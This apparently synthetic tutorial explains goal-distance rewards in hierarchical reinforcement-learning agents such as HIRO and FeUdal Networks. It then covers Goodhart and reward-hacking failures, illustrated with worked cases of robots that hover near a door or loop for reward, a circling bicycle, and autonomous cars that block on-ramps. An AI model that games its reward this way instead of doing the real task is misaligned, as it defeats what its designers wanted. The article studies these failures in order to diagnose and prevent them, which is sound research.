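# Goal-distance rewards in hierarchical agents, and how optimising them can defeat the real task

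## Goal-distance rewards and two-level agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A common type is the goal-distance reward, which increases as the agent gets closer to a stated goal. Hierarchical agents, in which a higher policy sets intermediate goals and a lower policy carries them out, rely heavily on such rewards because the lower policy can then learn from every step. The reward is also a proxy for what the designers want. They may want a robot to get out of a maze, while the reward that trains its legs depends only on its distance from the latest waypoint.

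### Crossing a room

Take a robot at one wall of an empty room, with a door ten metres away. At each time step $t$ the robot observes a state $s_t$ (its position, heading and joint angles, say) and chooses an action $a_t$ (a set of motor commands). The environment answers with a new state $s_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_t$. The rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, is the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected discounted return:

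$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return, and the same reward after 200 steps adds about 0.13. A policy that takes longer to reach the door therefore earns a lower return.

The task reward defines what the designers want. For this robot, the simplest choice is 1 on reaching the door and 0 at every other step. This reward is sparse, which makes it hard to learn from. An untrained robot moves more or less at random. If each step takes it ten centimetres in a random direction, its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it needs about 10,000 steps to drift ten metres, while a straight walk takes 100. Until the robot first reaches the door by chance, every attempt scores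 zero and the learning algorithm cannot rank the attempts. Longer tasks with sparse rewards are harder still. Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026) describe the chance of stumbling on a reward in such settings as exponentially low in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*.

A dense reward gives the algorithm information at every step, and the obvious one here is minus the remaining distance to the door. The reward is −9.9 for a first step towards the door and −10 for a step on the spot, so the algorithm can tell the two apart before the robot has reached anything. Over 100 steps, ignoring the discount, the rewards add up to −495 for the straight walk and −1,000 for standing still. In an empty room, the same walk is best under both the sparse and the dense reward, but this isn't guaranteed once the room has furniture in it.

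The robot so far has a single fixed destination. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes the goal $g$ as a second input, so one network can learn to reach the door, the window or the far corner. It needs a reward for every possible goal, and a sparse version is easy to write down. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 0 or 1 that depends on the state, action and goal, and trains the policy to maximise expected return over a distribution of goals. But a sparse reward for every goal multiplies the original difficulty, since the robot now has to hit each kind of goal by accident before it can learn much about it.

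Distance avoids that problem because one formula works for all goals. Nobody has to write a separate success test for the window, and every state yields a usable number for every goal. But it requires a goal space, which is a set of coordinates, either raw state variables or learned features, in which both the goal and the robot's current situation have a position. A reach reward is a reward for being near a goal in that space, or for getting nearer to it.

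### Why split the agent in two

A distance to the final goal helps less when the goal is far off and the route bends. Hierarchical reinforcement learning breaks the route up. A higher-level policy, the manager, picks a nearby subgoal. A lower-level policy, the worker, moves the robot's joints so as to reach it, and after a while the manager picks another. (Many papers say "high-level policy" and "low-level policy" for the same two parts.)

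*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes three main problems that this arrangement can help with: exploration, credit assignment and transfer. An agent that commits to a subgoal for many steps covers more ground than one that picks each action afresh. Credit assignment, which means working out which decisions led to a result, gets easier when the algorithm can look back over a few dozen subgoals instead of thousands of joint movements. Skills such as opening doors can also be reused in new tasks. The survey also points out that primitive actions alone can always express the best policy, so a hierarchy can at most match that policy and may rule it out. A decomposition that suits the problem badly can also slow learning. Hierarchical agents typically give up some final performance to learn from less data.

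Splitting the agent also raises a question that a single policy never faces, namely which reward goes to which part.

### HIRO: minus the distance to the subgoal

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced an agent called HIRO. Many later papers build on HIRO or use it as a baseline.

HIRO's manager acts once every $c$ steps, where $c$ is the subgoal interval. Its action is a subgoal $g_t$, which expresses a desired change of state: from the present state $s_t$, the worker should bring the robot close to $s_t + g_t$ by the end of the interval. The worker sees the state and the subgoal at every step and outputs motor commands. After each one, the algorithm gives the worker this reward:

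$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Here $s_t$ is the state in which the worker acted, $g_t$ is the change the manager asked for, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for ordinary straight-line length. The reward is minus the distance between the state the worker was supposed to reach and the state it did reach, so its maximum is zero, which the worker gets only when it reaches the requested state exactly.

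Because $g_t$ is a change relative to the current state, HIRO has to correct it as the robot moves, or the target would slide along ahead of the robot. Between the manager's decisions a fixed rule does this:

$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

Suppose the robot's position has just two coordinates. It stands at (2, 3) and the manager issues the subgoal (4, 0), which puts the target at (6, 3). The worker's first action moves the robot to (2.5, 3). The reward is −3.5 and the remaining subgoal becomes (3.5, 0), so the target is still (6, 3). Moving another half unit in the same direction earns −3. If the robot had stayed at (2, 3), each step would have earned −4.

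Only the manager learns from the task reward. HIRO sums the task reward over the $c$ steps of each interval and credits the total to the subgoal that the manager chose at the start. The worker trains only on states, subgoals, actions and reach rewards, so it gets the same reward for reaching a subgoal that is useless or harmful to the task as for reaching a good one. The manager alone must therefore learn to avoid choosing bad subgoals.

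The manager and worker learn at the same time, which makes the manager's old records misleading. A subgoal that made the worker stumble earlier in training may now produce a clean walk because the worker has improved. HIRO corrects for this by relabelling the subgoal in each old record. It considers ten candidates, including the original subgoal, and keeps the one under which the current worker would most probably have taken the recorded actions. This is the "off-policy correction" that gives HIRO part of its name. Off-policy learning means learning from data collected by an earlier version of the policy.

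Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and used all the position readings from its torso and joints as the goal space. In Ant Maze, the ant has to walk round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, heading straight for the target pushes a movable block into a position where it obstructs the path, so the ant must go round to the left and push the block aside. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and walk across it. Averaged over ten runs, the best policies from ten million steps of training succeeded 99% of the time in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

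Nachum and colleagues credit much of this to the worker's reward. Because subgoals are plain states, the worker gets a meaningful signal from the first step, before it can reach any subgoal and before the task reward is useful to the manager.

In all three navigation tasks, the task reward is also based on distance. At every step, it is the negative of the straight-line distance from the ant to the final target. The reported success rates come from a separate test of whether the ant is within 5 units of the target at the last of 500 steps. Each run therefore involves three measures: the worker's distance to its subgoal, the manager's distance to the target, and the success test. In Ant Push, even the manager's distance measure makes the wrong first move look attractive.

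### FeUdal Networks: paying for direction

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), published a year before HIRO, differs from it in two ways. The manager gives the worker a direction rather than a place to reach, and the worker also receives some of the task reward.

The directions live in a learned goal space. A neural network compresses the screen of a video game into a vector $s_t$, and the manager outputs a direction $g_t$ in the space of such vectors, which it expects to pay off over the next $c$ steps ($c$ was 10 in the experiments). The worker's reach reward compares the movement that took place with the movements the manager commanded:

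$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

For each of the last $c$ steps, the formula computes the cosine of the angle between the change in state since that step, $s_t - s_{t-i}$, and the direction the manager gave then, $g_{t-i}$. It then averages these cosines. The cosine is 1 for movement in exactly the commanded direction, 0 for movement at right angles to it and −1 for movement the opposite way. It doesn't depend on the length of the movement, so an agent that moves a twentieth of a unit in the right direction scores as high as one that moves half a unit. In the HIRO example above, the same two movements would earn −3.95 and −3.5.

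Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and because the same direction can be useful in many places. In the submarine game Seaquest, one command came to mean swimming up for air.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's original feudal scheme of 1993 hid the task reward completely from the lower levels. In FeUdal Networks, the worker instead maximises the task return plus $\alpha$ times the return from its reach reward, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the 2017 experiments, workers with this mixture did better than workers with the reach reward alone. HIRO, although newer, is closer to the 1993 design in how it treats the task reward.

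Whether target positions or directions make better subgoals is less settled than either paper may suggest. In the FeUdal Networks experiments, a variant with absolute target positions did clearly worse than one with directions. When Nachum and colleagues put a cosine reward into HIRO, success fell to 16% in the maze and below 10% in Push and Fall. The domains differ a great deal, since the FeUdal agent mostly plays video games from pixels and HIRO controls a robot whose coordinates are fully known. Nachum and colleagues also had to rebuild the FeUdal components because the official code was not public. The results seem to support little more than the conclusion that straight-line distance works well where the coordinates already mean something.

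### Still the usual reward

The default reward for the low-level policy, or worker, is still the negative distance to the subgoal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reward that the low-level policy "often receives". The search-and-rescue agent of Elashaal and colleagues uses the same formula for its worker and the summed task reward for its manager. In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) observe that most attempts to enrich rewards in hierarchical agents focus on the worker's distance term, while the manager usually receives only the sparse task reward.

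Even critics of the formula tend to keep it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *From Connectivity to Rewards* that Euclidean distance ignores which states connect to which, but they still train their worker on negative distance plus a correction term. HERAKLES is an exception. Its manager is a language model that states subgoals in words, and there is no ready-made measure of distance between two sentences. Its worker earns 1 for achieving a subgoal and 0 otherwise.

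The reward alone does not make such agents reliable. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, keep HIRO's division of rewards but change how the manager estimates the value of a subgoal. Their runs of HIRO, also with ten million steps, succeeded 9.6% of the time in Ant Fall and never in Ant Push, while their method reached 32.8% and 14%. Both sets of results are far below HIRO's 2018 success rates of 66% and 92%, respectively. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the 2018 figures are for the best policy found during training, but the original success rates may not be typical of the method.

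In all of these agents except HERAKLES, the worker learns to improve on a measure of nearness or direction that someone chose because it was easy to learn from. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that, in many simulated environments, optimising an imperfect reward past a certain point often made performance on the true objective worse. A weak worker that barely reaches its subgoals is unlikely to get to that point, but one that becomes very good at its own reward might.

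## What counts as a Goodhart failure

In a simplified version of the robot and door example, training can produce only three policies. Under "wander", the robot drifts about the room and gets through the door one time in ten. Under "finish", it walks to the door and goes through every time, which ends the attempt. Under "hover", it stops just short of the door and stays there until time runs out. The task reward is 1 for getting through. The reach reward is now a positive amount at every step, larger when the robot is closer to the door, so the robot keeps collecting it while hovering but gets no more after going through. The numbers in the table are invented and ignore the discount. The last three columns give the total return when the designer adds the reach reward to the task reward with a weight $b$.

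| Policy | Task return | Reach return | Total, b = 0.001 | Total, b = 0.01 | Total, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wander | 0.1 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Finish | 1 | 60 | 1.06 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Hover | 0 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

If the designer uses the reach reward alone, training moves the robot from wander to finish to hover, because each change raises the reach return. The task return rises from 0.1 to 1 and then falls to 0, but an engineer who watched only the reach return would see steady improvement.

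A Goodhart failure has this rise and fall: optimising the proxy helps the true objective up to some point and harms it afterwards. Karwowski and colleagues measure the size of the fall with a quantity they call the normalised drop height. They rescale each return so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then compute

$$\text{NDH} = \max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} J_{R_0}(\pi_\lambda) - J_{R_0}(\pi_1)$$

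Here $R_0$ is the true reward, $J_{R_0}(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under it, and $\pi_\lambda$ is the policy that results from optimising the proxy with pressure $\lambda$, where 1 is full optimisation. The formula subtracts the true return at full optimisation from the best true return reached as the pressure increases. For the robot, the drop is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible.

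The initial rise matters to the definition because it excludes proxies that were never reasonable stand-ins for the goal. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising it lowers the true return, but they don't count the result as reward hacking.

Adding the task reward back in helps only if the reach reward's weight, $b$, is small enough. Finishing beats hovering when $1 + 60b > 90b$, or $b < 1/30$. At $b = 1/30$, both policies score 3. The threshold also depends on how long the robot can hover. If a longer time limit let it collect 180 instead of 90, the threshold would drop to 1/120, even with both rewards unchanged.

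### Hackable rewards

The table allows a designer to check every policy by hand. For the general case, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a definition that covers any two reward functions. Rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

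Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return on one reward while lowering the return on the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable. Two policies that score the same on one reward and differently on the other do not make the rewards hackable.

The task and reach rewards are unhackable when wander and finish are the only policies available, but adding hover makes them hackable. Hackability therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the rewards. A worker too clumsy to hold its position by the door might be safe with a reward that a more skilful worker would exploit.

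A reward can also be hackable and still rank the right policy highest. At $b = 0.01$, finish, the right policy, scores highest. But hover has a higher total than wander (0.9 against 0.3) and a lower task return (0 against 0.1). Training could move the robot from wander to hover, raising the total while lowering the task return. To rule out this reversal, $b$ has to be no more than 1/700.

Some simplifications of a reward are safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. If it covers only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as all of them together matter no more than any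 single thing the reward includes.

Their main theorem shows that if two rewards are unhackable and each gives different returns to at least some of the policies considered, they must rank all those policies in exactly the same order. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. The result still holds if the set is restricted to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, because both restricted sets still contain an open set.

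The robot shows why randomness has this effect. At $b = 0.001$, the total ranks the three policies in the same order as the task return. Now let the robot toss a weighted coin before each attempt, so that it finishes 5% of the time and hovers 95% of the time. Its task return is 0.05, half that of wander, but its total is about 0.14, above wander's 0.12. The order has reversed again. A similar coin works for any positive $b$, however small. (The coin is a simplification, because the robot has to remember the result throughout the attempt. Skalse and colleagues prove the theorem for policies without such a memory by a longer argument.)

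The opposite result holds for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. If at least two of the policies behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and does not value them all equally.

For someone who trains robots, the theorem is best read as ruling out a blanket guarantee. It doesn't strictly apply to a machine with continuous joint angles, and the coin-tossing robot loses only 0.05 of task return compared with wander. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. For example, training on the proxy is unlikely to find a complicated behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the task, so that behaviour is no danger. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the loss is below some small threshold.

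Laidlaw and colleagues find the definition too restrictive and instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour before optimisation. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true return below that of the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally, but the autonomous cars maximised it by blocking the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, the cars on the ramp stopped, and the true return fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition.

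The two approaches can give different results. With wander as the base policy, hover counts as reward hacking because its task return of 0 is below wander's 0.1. If the hovering robot sometimes slipped through the door by accident and averaged 0.2, hover would no longer count, although the task return would still have dropped by 0.8 from its peak. When a worker starts out moving at random, the base policy's return is very low and easy to exceed, so the drop from the peak seems the more useful measure.

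### Why more training can turn a good policy into a bad one

None of these definitions explains why training would carry on past the good policy. Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. For every combination of state and action, count how often a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The resulting list of numbers, which they call the occupancy measure and write as $\eta^\pi$, gives the coordinates of a point, so each policy becomes a point in space. Its return is each count times the matching reward, added up:

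$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners, usually in many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and the polytope is two-dimensional.

A reward is then a direction in this space, and its best policy is the point furthest in that direction. After a projection removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect how policies compare, the angle between two rewards measures how much they differ. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90°, moving a policy from the interior of the polytope straight along the proxy direction also increases the true reward, at least at first.

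Eventually the policy reaches a side of the polytope and can't go any further in the proxy direction. The fastest way to increase the proxy is then to slide along the side, which may reduce the true return. Suppose the two rewards are 50° apart. In the interior, each unit of movement along the proxy direction gains 0.64 of true return (the cosine of 50°, with both rewards scaled to length 1). The policy then hits a side whose perpendicular lies between the two reward directions, 30° from the proxy. Sliding along this side means moving at 60° to the proxy, which still gains 0.5 of proxy return per unit of movement. But this movement is at 110° to the true reward, so it loses 0.34 of true return. If the true reward had been only 20° from the proxy, in the same direction, the slide would have been at 80° to it and would have gained 0.17.

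The true return can fall only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the side, so closer proxies are safer. But Karwowski and colleagues also prove that when a policy always moves in the direction of fastest proxy increase, its proxy gain per unit of movement never goes up. Later sides therefore have perpendiculars closer to the proxy direction, which makes drops more likely as optimisation continues. For example, a side whose perpendicular is 10° from the proxy would make even the proxy that is 20° off harmful. They also derive a rule for early stopping from this geometry.

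Switching from finish to hover gains 30 units of reach return and loses 1 unit of task return, so it changes the total by $30b - 1$, where $b$ is the weight on reach return. This change is zero at $b = 1/30$. As $b$ rises past that value, the best policy switches from finish to hover, and a fully optimised agent's task return drops from 1 to 0 without a gradual decline that would give warning.

Real training does not follow this path exactly. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to approximate the direction of fastest increase, because they resemble gradient methods. That is plausible for small tables of action probabilities, but much less certain for a neural network, where changing the action in one state also changes it in others.

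### A drop in one case out of five

To see how often such drops occur, Karwowski and colleagues generated a large number of small environments. They used square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and environments of up to 512 states with random transitions. For each one they drew two rewards at random, $R_0$ to serve as the true reward and $R_1$ as a contrast, and set a random share of the values to zero. They then blended the two into ten proxies:

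$$R_t = (1-t)R_0 + tR_1$$

The researchers optimised each proxy at a range of pressures, from nearly random behaviour to nearly perfect optimisation, and recorded the true return. In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true return fell from an earlier peak as optimisation pressure increased. In follow-up runs, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of about 0.29. With closer proxies, the true return tended to peak later. The number of states made no significant difference.

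A common way to use distance rewards is to add $b$ times the reach reward to the task reward. The blend $R_t$ has the same form, since dividing it by $1-t$ gives $R_0$ plus $t/(1-t)$ times $R_1$. A worker like HIRO's, which trains on the reach reward alone, corresponds to $t = 1$.

The 19.3% figure doesn't estimate how often distance rewards fail, because the second reward in these experiments was random. Distance to a goal agrees with the task over much of an empty room and goes wrong in particular places for particular reasons, so the rate for distance rewards could be well above or below 19.3%. The figure also depends on the mixture of angles and environments the experimenters chose. They used no hierarchical agents, and they computed the policies with value iteration, which solves a small, fully known environment almost exactly, so no agent could fail because it had explored too little.

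Rewards that people design by hand may be worse. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for several environments and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Pan's team was looking for failures, though, so that fraction isn't a base rate either.

### Telling a wrong optimum from a learning trap

A robot may hover because hovering earns the most reward, or because training never found a policy that earns more. Assuming exact optimisation obscures this difference, which matters a great deal in practice. Skalse and colleagues note that many known examples of reward hacking are not optimal even for the proxy, since reinforcement learning often settles on inferior policies.

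Scoring the failed policy and a successful one on the training reward separates the two cases. With $b = 0.05$, hover scores 4.5 and finish scores 4. This is a wrong optimum, where a policy that fails the task scores higher than one that succeeds. More training or better exploration won't fix this, and may help the robot find the failure sooner. The designer has to change the reward, the time limit or the set of possible behaviours. With $b = 0.01$, hover scores 0.9 and finish scores 1.6. A robot that still hovers is in a learning trap, where the successful policy scores highest but training has settled on a worse one. This can happen when a robot gets stuck in a dead end close to its target. Better exploration or a few demonstrations might fix the problem.

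The successful policy can come from a hand-written controller, a person with a joystick or a separate training run. It must have the same starting positions and time limit as the failed one, and the score must include every term of the trained reward. The comparison must also use the training discount, since undiscounted totals can give the wrong answer. In a two-level agent, each level has its own trained reward and needs its own comparison.

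The test's result depends on how well the successful policy does the task. A clumsy demonstrator might score below the hovering robot when an efficient one would score above it, and the designer would then wrongly blame the reward. The designer can also wrongly clear the reward, because the successful policy may outscore the failure that training found but score below one that nobody has seen. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, for which better optimisation produced a cartwheel that scored far above all earlier results and broke the simulator. The test is therefore worth repeating after any large improvement in the training method.

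An under-trained robot fails this comparison in the same way as one in a learning trap. At $b = 0.01$, wander scores 0.3, well below finish. If training continues, an under-trained robot keeps improving, while a trapped one does not, even over a long extension. This is a matter of degree, since a robot on a long plateau may still escape. Several runs from different random starts give better evidence than one long run.

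Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem, in which the reward is right and the agent succeeds in training, but it has learned to pursue something that merely coincided with the goal. Suppose that the door was always in the east wall during training. The robot may have learned to walk east, in which case it will go to the wrong place if someone moves the door to the north wall. This policy scores as well as a correct one in the original room, but it scores badly on the same reward in the new room, provided that the reward is measured from the door's new position. A wrong optimum, by contrast, scores well on the trained reward while failing at the real task. The remedy for goal misgeneralisation here is more varied training, and changing the weight on the reach reward would not help.

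### Four variants of Goodhart's law

A designer can know that a reward has the wrong optimum without knowing why the measure failed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They define these for a "regulator" who uses a metric to select or change the state of a system. A distance reward can fail in each of these ways, though some fit better than others.

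In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score means choosing partly for lucky errors. Suppose an engineer trains fifty robots and keeps the one with the shortest measured distance to the door. If the measurement errors vary as much as the true distances do, and both follow a bell curve, a robot that measures two metres better than average will on average be only one metre better. This happens with every inexact measure. The engineer still does better by choosing the best score than by choosing at random, so the result is disappointing, but true performance does not fall. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this does not seem to be what the original law was about, and the objection seems right for the rise and fall in the hovering robot's performance.

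Noise can do damage if its distribution has a long tail, meaning that huge errors are not very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. A worrying case would be a position sensor that is usually accurate to a centimetre but occasionally reports that the robot is at the door when it is across the room.

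In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. While a robot wanders at random, the attempts that bring it close to the door are also the ones that sometimes take it through, so distance looks like a good guide. Training then takes it somewhere it rarely went before, perhaps the corner between the door frame and a cupboard, where it is very close but can't get through. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the extremal and regressional variants to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation, and points out that a sudden change in behaviour is harder to anticipate. The extremal variant fits distance rewards well, especially those a designer checked only on ordinary behaviour.

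Causal failures come from intervening, and the version closest to a distance reward is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where someone changes the metric without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. A wheeled robot that estimates its position by counting turns of its wheels could push against a wall and let them spin, which would shrink its estimated distance to the door while it stayed put. HIRO's simulated ant couldn't do this, because its reward uses true coordinates from the simulator. Causal and extremal failures are also hard to tell apart in reinforcement learning, because an agent always acts on the world and never just picks from existing states. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)* has a similar difficulty with learned rewards for language models. A model of answer quality might reward length because informative answers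 tend to be long, and optimising against it would then produce longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, such a causal failure would probably look much like a regressional one in its experiments.

The adversarial variant needs a second agent with its own goals, which a worker lacks before training, so most of this category fits workers poorly. The exception is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Similarly, a robot rewarded for each metre it moves closer to a door, with no penalty for moving away, can step back and earn the reward for the same metre again. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. HIRO's worker has no old goal, so its goal is the metric alone, while the worker in FeUdal Networks combines the task reward with the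 metric from the start.

Hover doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. The robot's sensors are accurate, it really is near the door, and even a wandering robot passes through the same spot. Each reach reward fairly describes the state in which the robot earns it. The total is misleading because the robot can stay near the door and collect the reward again at every step, which a model that scores one state at a time can't represent.

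## Rewards that can be collected without finishing the task

A return is a sum over steps, so a small reward or penalty that recurs at every step can outweigh a large one that comes once. To keep the arithmetic short, the robot here moves along a line one cell at a time, so its distance $d$ from the goal is the number of steps left. The discount is 0.99 unless stated otherwise. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as a single immediate reward of 100.

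### Looping

Suppose the designer pays 1 for each step nearer to the goal, nothing for a step away, and 10 on arrival. From distance 3, going straight to the goal returns

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 (1 + 10) \approx 12.8$$

The robot can also step nearer, step back and repeat. It then earns 1 at every second step, and the return is

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50$$

This is a wrong optimum, and longer training won't help. A larger prize would, but it has to be nearly five times as large. One step from the goal, the robot can finish for 1 plus the prize or step back and start looping for about 49.7, so the prize has to be about 49. A time limit also works if it is short, because looping to the end beats going straight only in episodes of 29 steps or more. (In a longer episode, a robot that can see the clock may do both, looping first and walking to the goal just before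 time runs out.)

A more direct fix is to subtract 1 for each step away. The loop then returns only 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − …, or about 0.5. The return stays above zero because each penalty comes one step after the reward it offsets, so it is discounted more. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the discounted change in a potential, corrects for this too. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping rewards to rewards that lack this form.

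The classic case of looping involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. A very sparse signal can be enough for balancing. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) describes an agent that could turn the handlebars and shift its weight, and that received only a punishment for each fall. After about 500 falls on average, it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

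In their first experiments on riding a bicycle to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far off, a bicycle on such a circle collects reward for the half of each lap when it heads towards the goal and loses nothing during the other half. Each lap is 126 to 314 metres long, so the agent could keep its balance. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that their reward function did reward the circling. Depending on the sizes of the two rewards, circling may have earned more than reaching the goal, which would make it a wrong optimum, or less, which would make it a learning trap.

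Klassen adds a small example with no discounting, in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal changes the total for a step forward and a step back from −2 to +1. Repeating the two steps enough times will earn more than the reward for reaching the goal, however large that reward is.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested a simplified version of the bicycle problem in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent started in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid and had to reach the opposite corner within 10,000 steps. It received a reward at the goal and, in one variant, an extra 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse as training went on because it had discovered a loop. At their discount of 0.99, the bonuses for going back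 and forth are worth 50, while those on the shortest route, which takes just under 40 steps, are worth about 32.

The same kind of bonus did less damage in their other task, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The agent earned the bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. An agent stuck in a loop may still do well, since the task is to keep going for as long as possible. But a cart that holds the pole perfectly upright, which is ideal for the task, earns no bonus.

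*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent bicycle robot with a safer direction reward, equal to 1.5 times the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the goal. The cosine is negative when the robot heads away, so riding in a steady circle far from the goal earns about nothing. But the cosine doesn't depend on speed, so the robot can still collect reward by approaching slowly and retreating quickly. Ignoring the turns, if it approaches for four seconds and retreats over the same ground in one, it gains a net three seconds' worth of approach reward without ending any closer to the goal.

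### Hovering

The designer could reward the robot's position instead of its movement, giving $1/(1+d)$ at each step and a further 10 on arrival, which ends the episode. A robot at distance 1 that finishes on its next step receives 1 + 10 = 11. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at distance 1 indefinitely gives a return of 0.5/0.01 = 50. If the episode has a time limit, staying until the end gives a higher return than finishing at once whenever at least 25 steps are left.

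The discount acts much like a time limit here. With a discount of 0.9, staying is worth only 5, so the robot should finish. Above about 0.955, staying is worth more than finishing. A designer who raises the discount to make the robot plan further ahead may therefore cause it to hover instead of finishing.

The rule for ending the episode matters just as much. If the episode continues after arrival, a robot that stays on the goal earns 1 at every step, worth 100, and hovering at distance 1 is no longer attractive. Besides the direction term, the bicycle robot of 2026 earns 10 per step for staying alive and 6 times $e^{-d}$ for closeness, where $d$ is its distance from the goal. Together these two terms give about 12 per step at one metre and 16 at the goal. If the bicycle can stay at the goal, it does best there. If arrival ended the episode, it would lose at least 12 for every step it had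 left by finishing.

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes a defence against this. The agent moves between panoramas of city streets and succeeds when it gets within 100 metres of its goal. To make learning easier, the designers gave it early rewards that rose from zero at 200 metres to the full goal reward at 100 metres. At 110 metres, the early reward is 90% of the goal reward, so an agent that could collect it at every step would have little reason to go on. The designers therefore gave it only once per panorama, and only while the agent was getting closer to the goal. They concede that a longer route may still earn slightly more than a short one. Their reported scores count only goals reached, not early rewards, so this flaw can't inflate the results.

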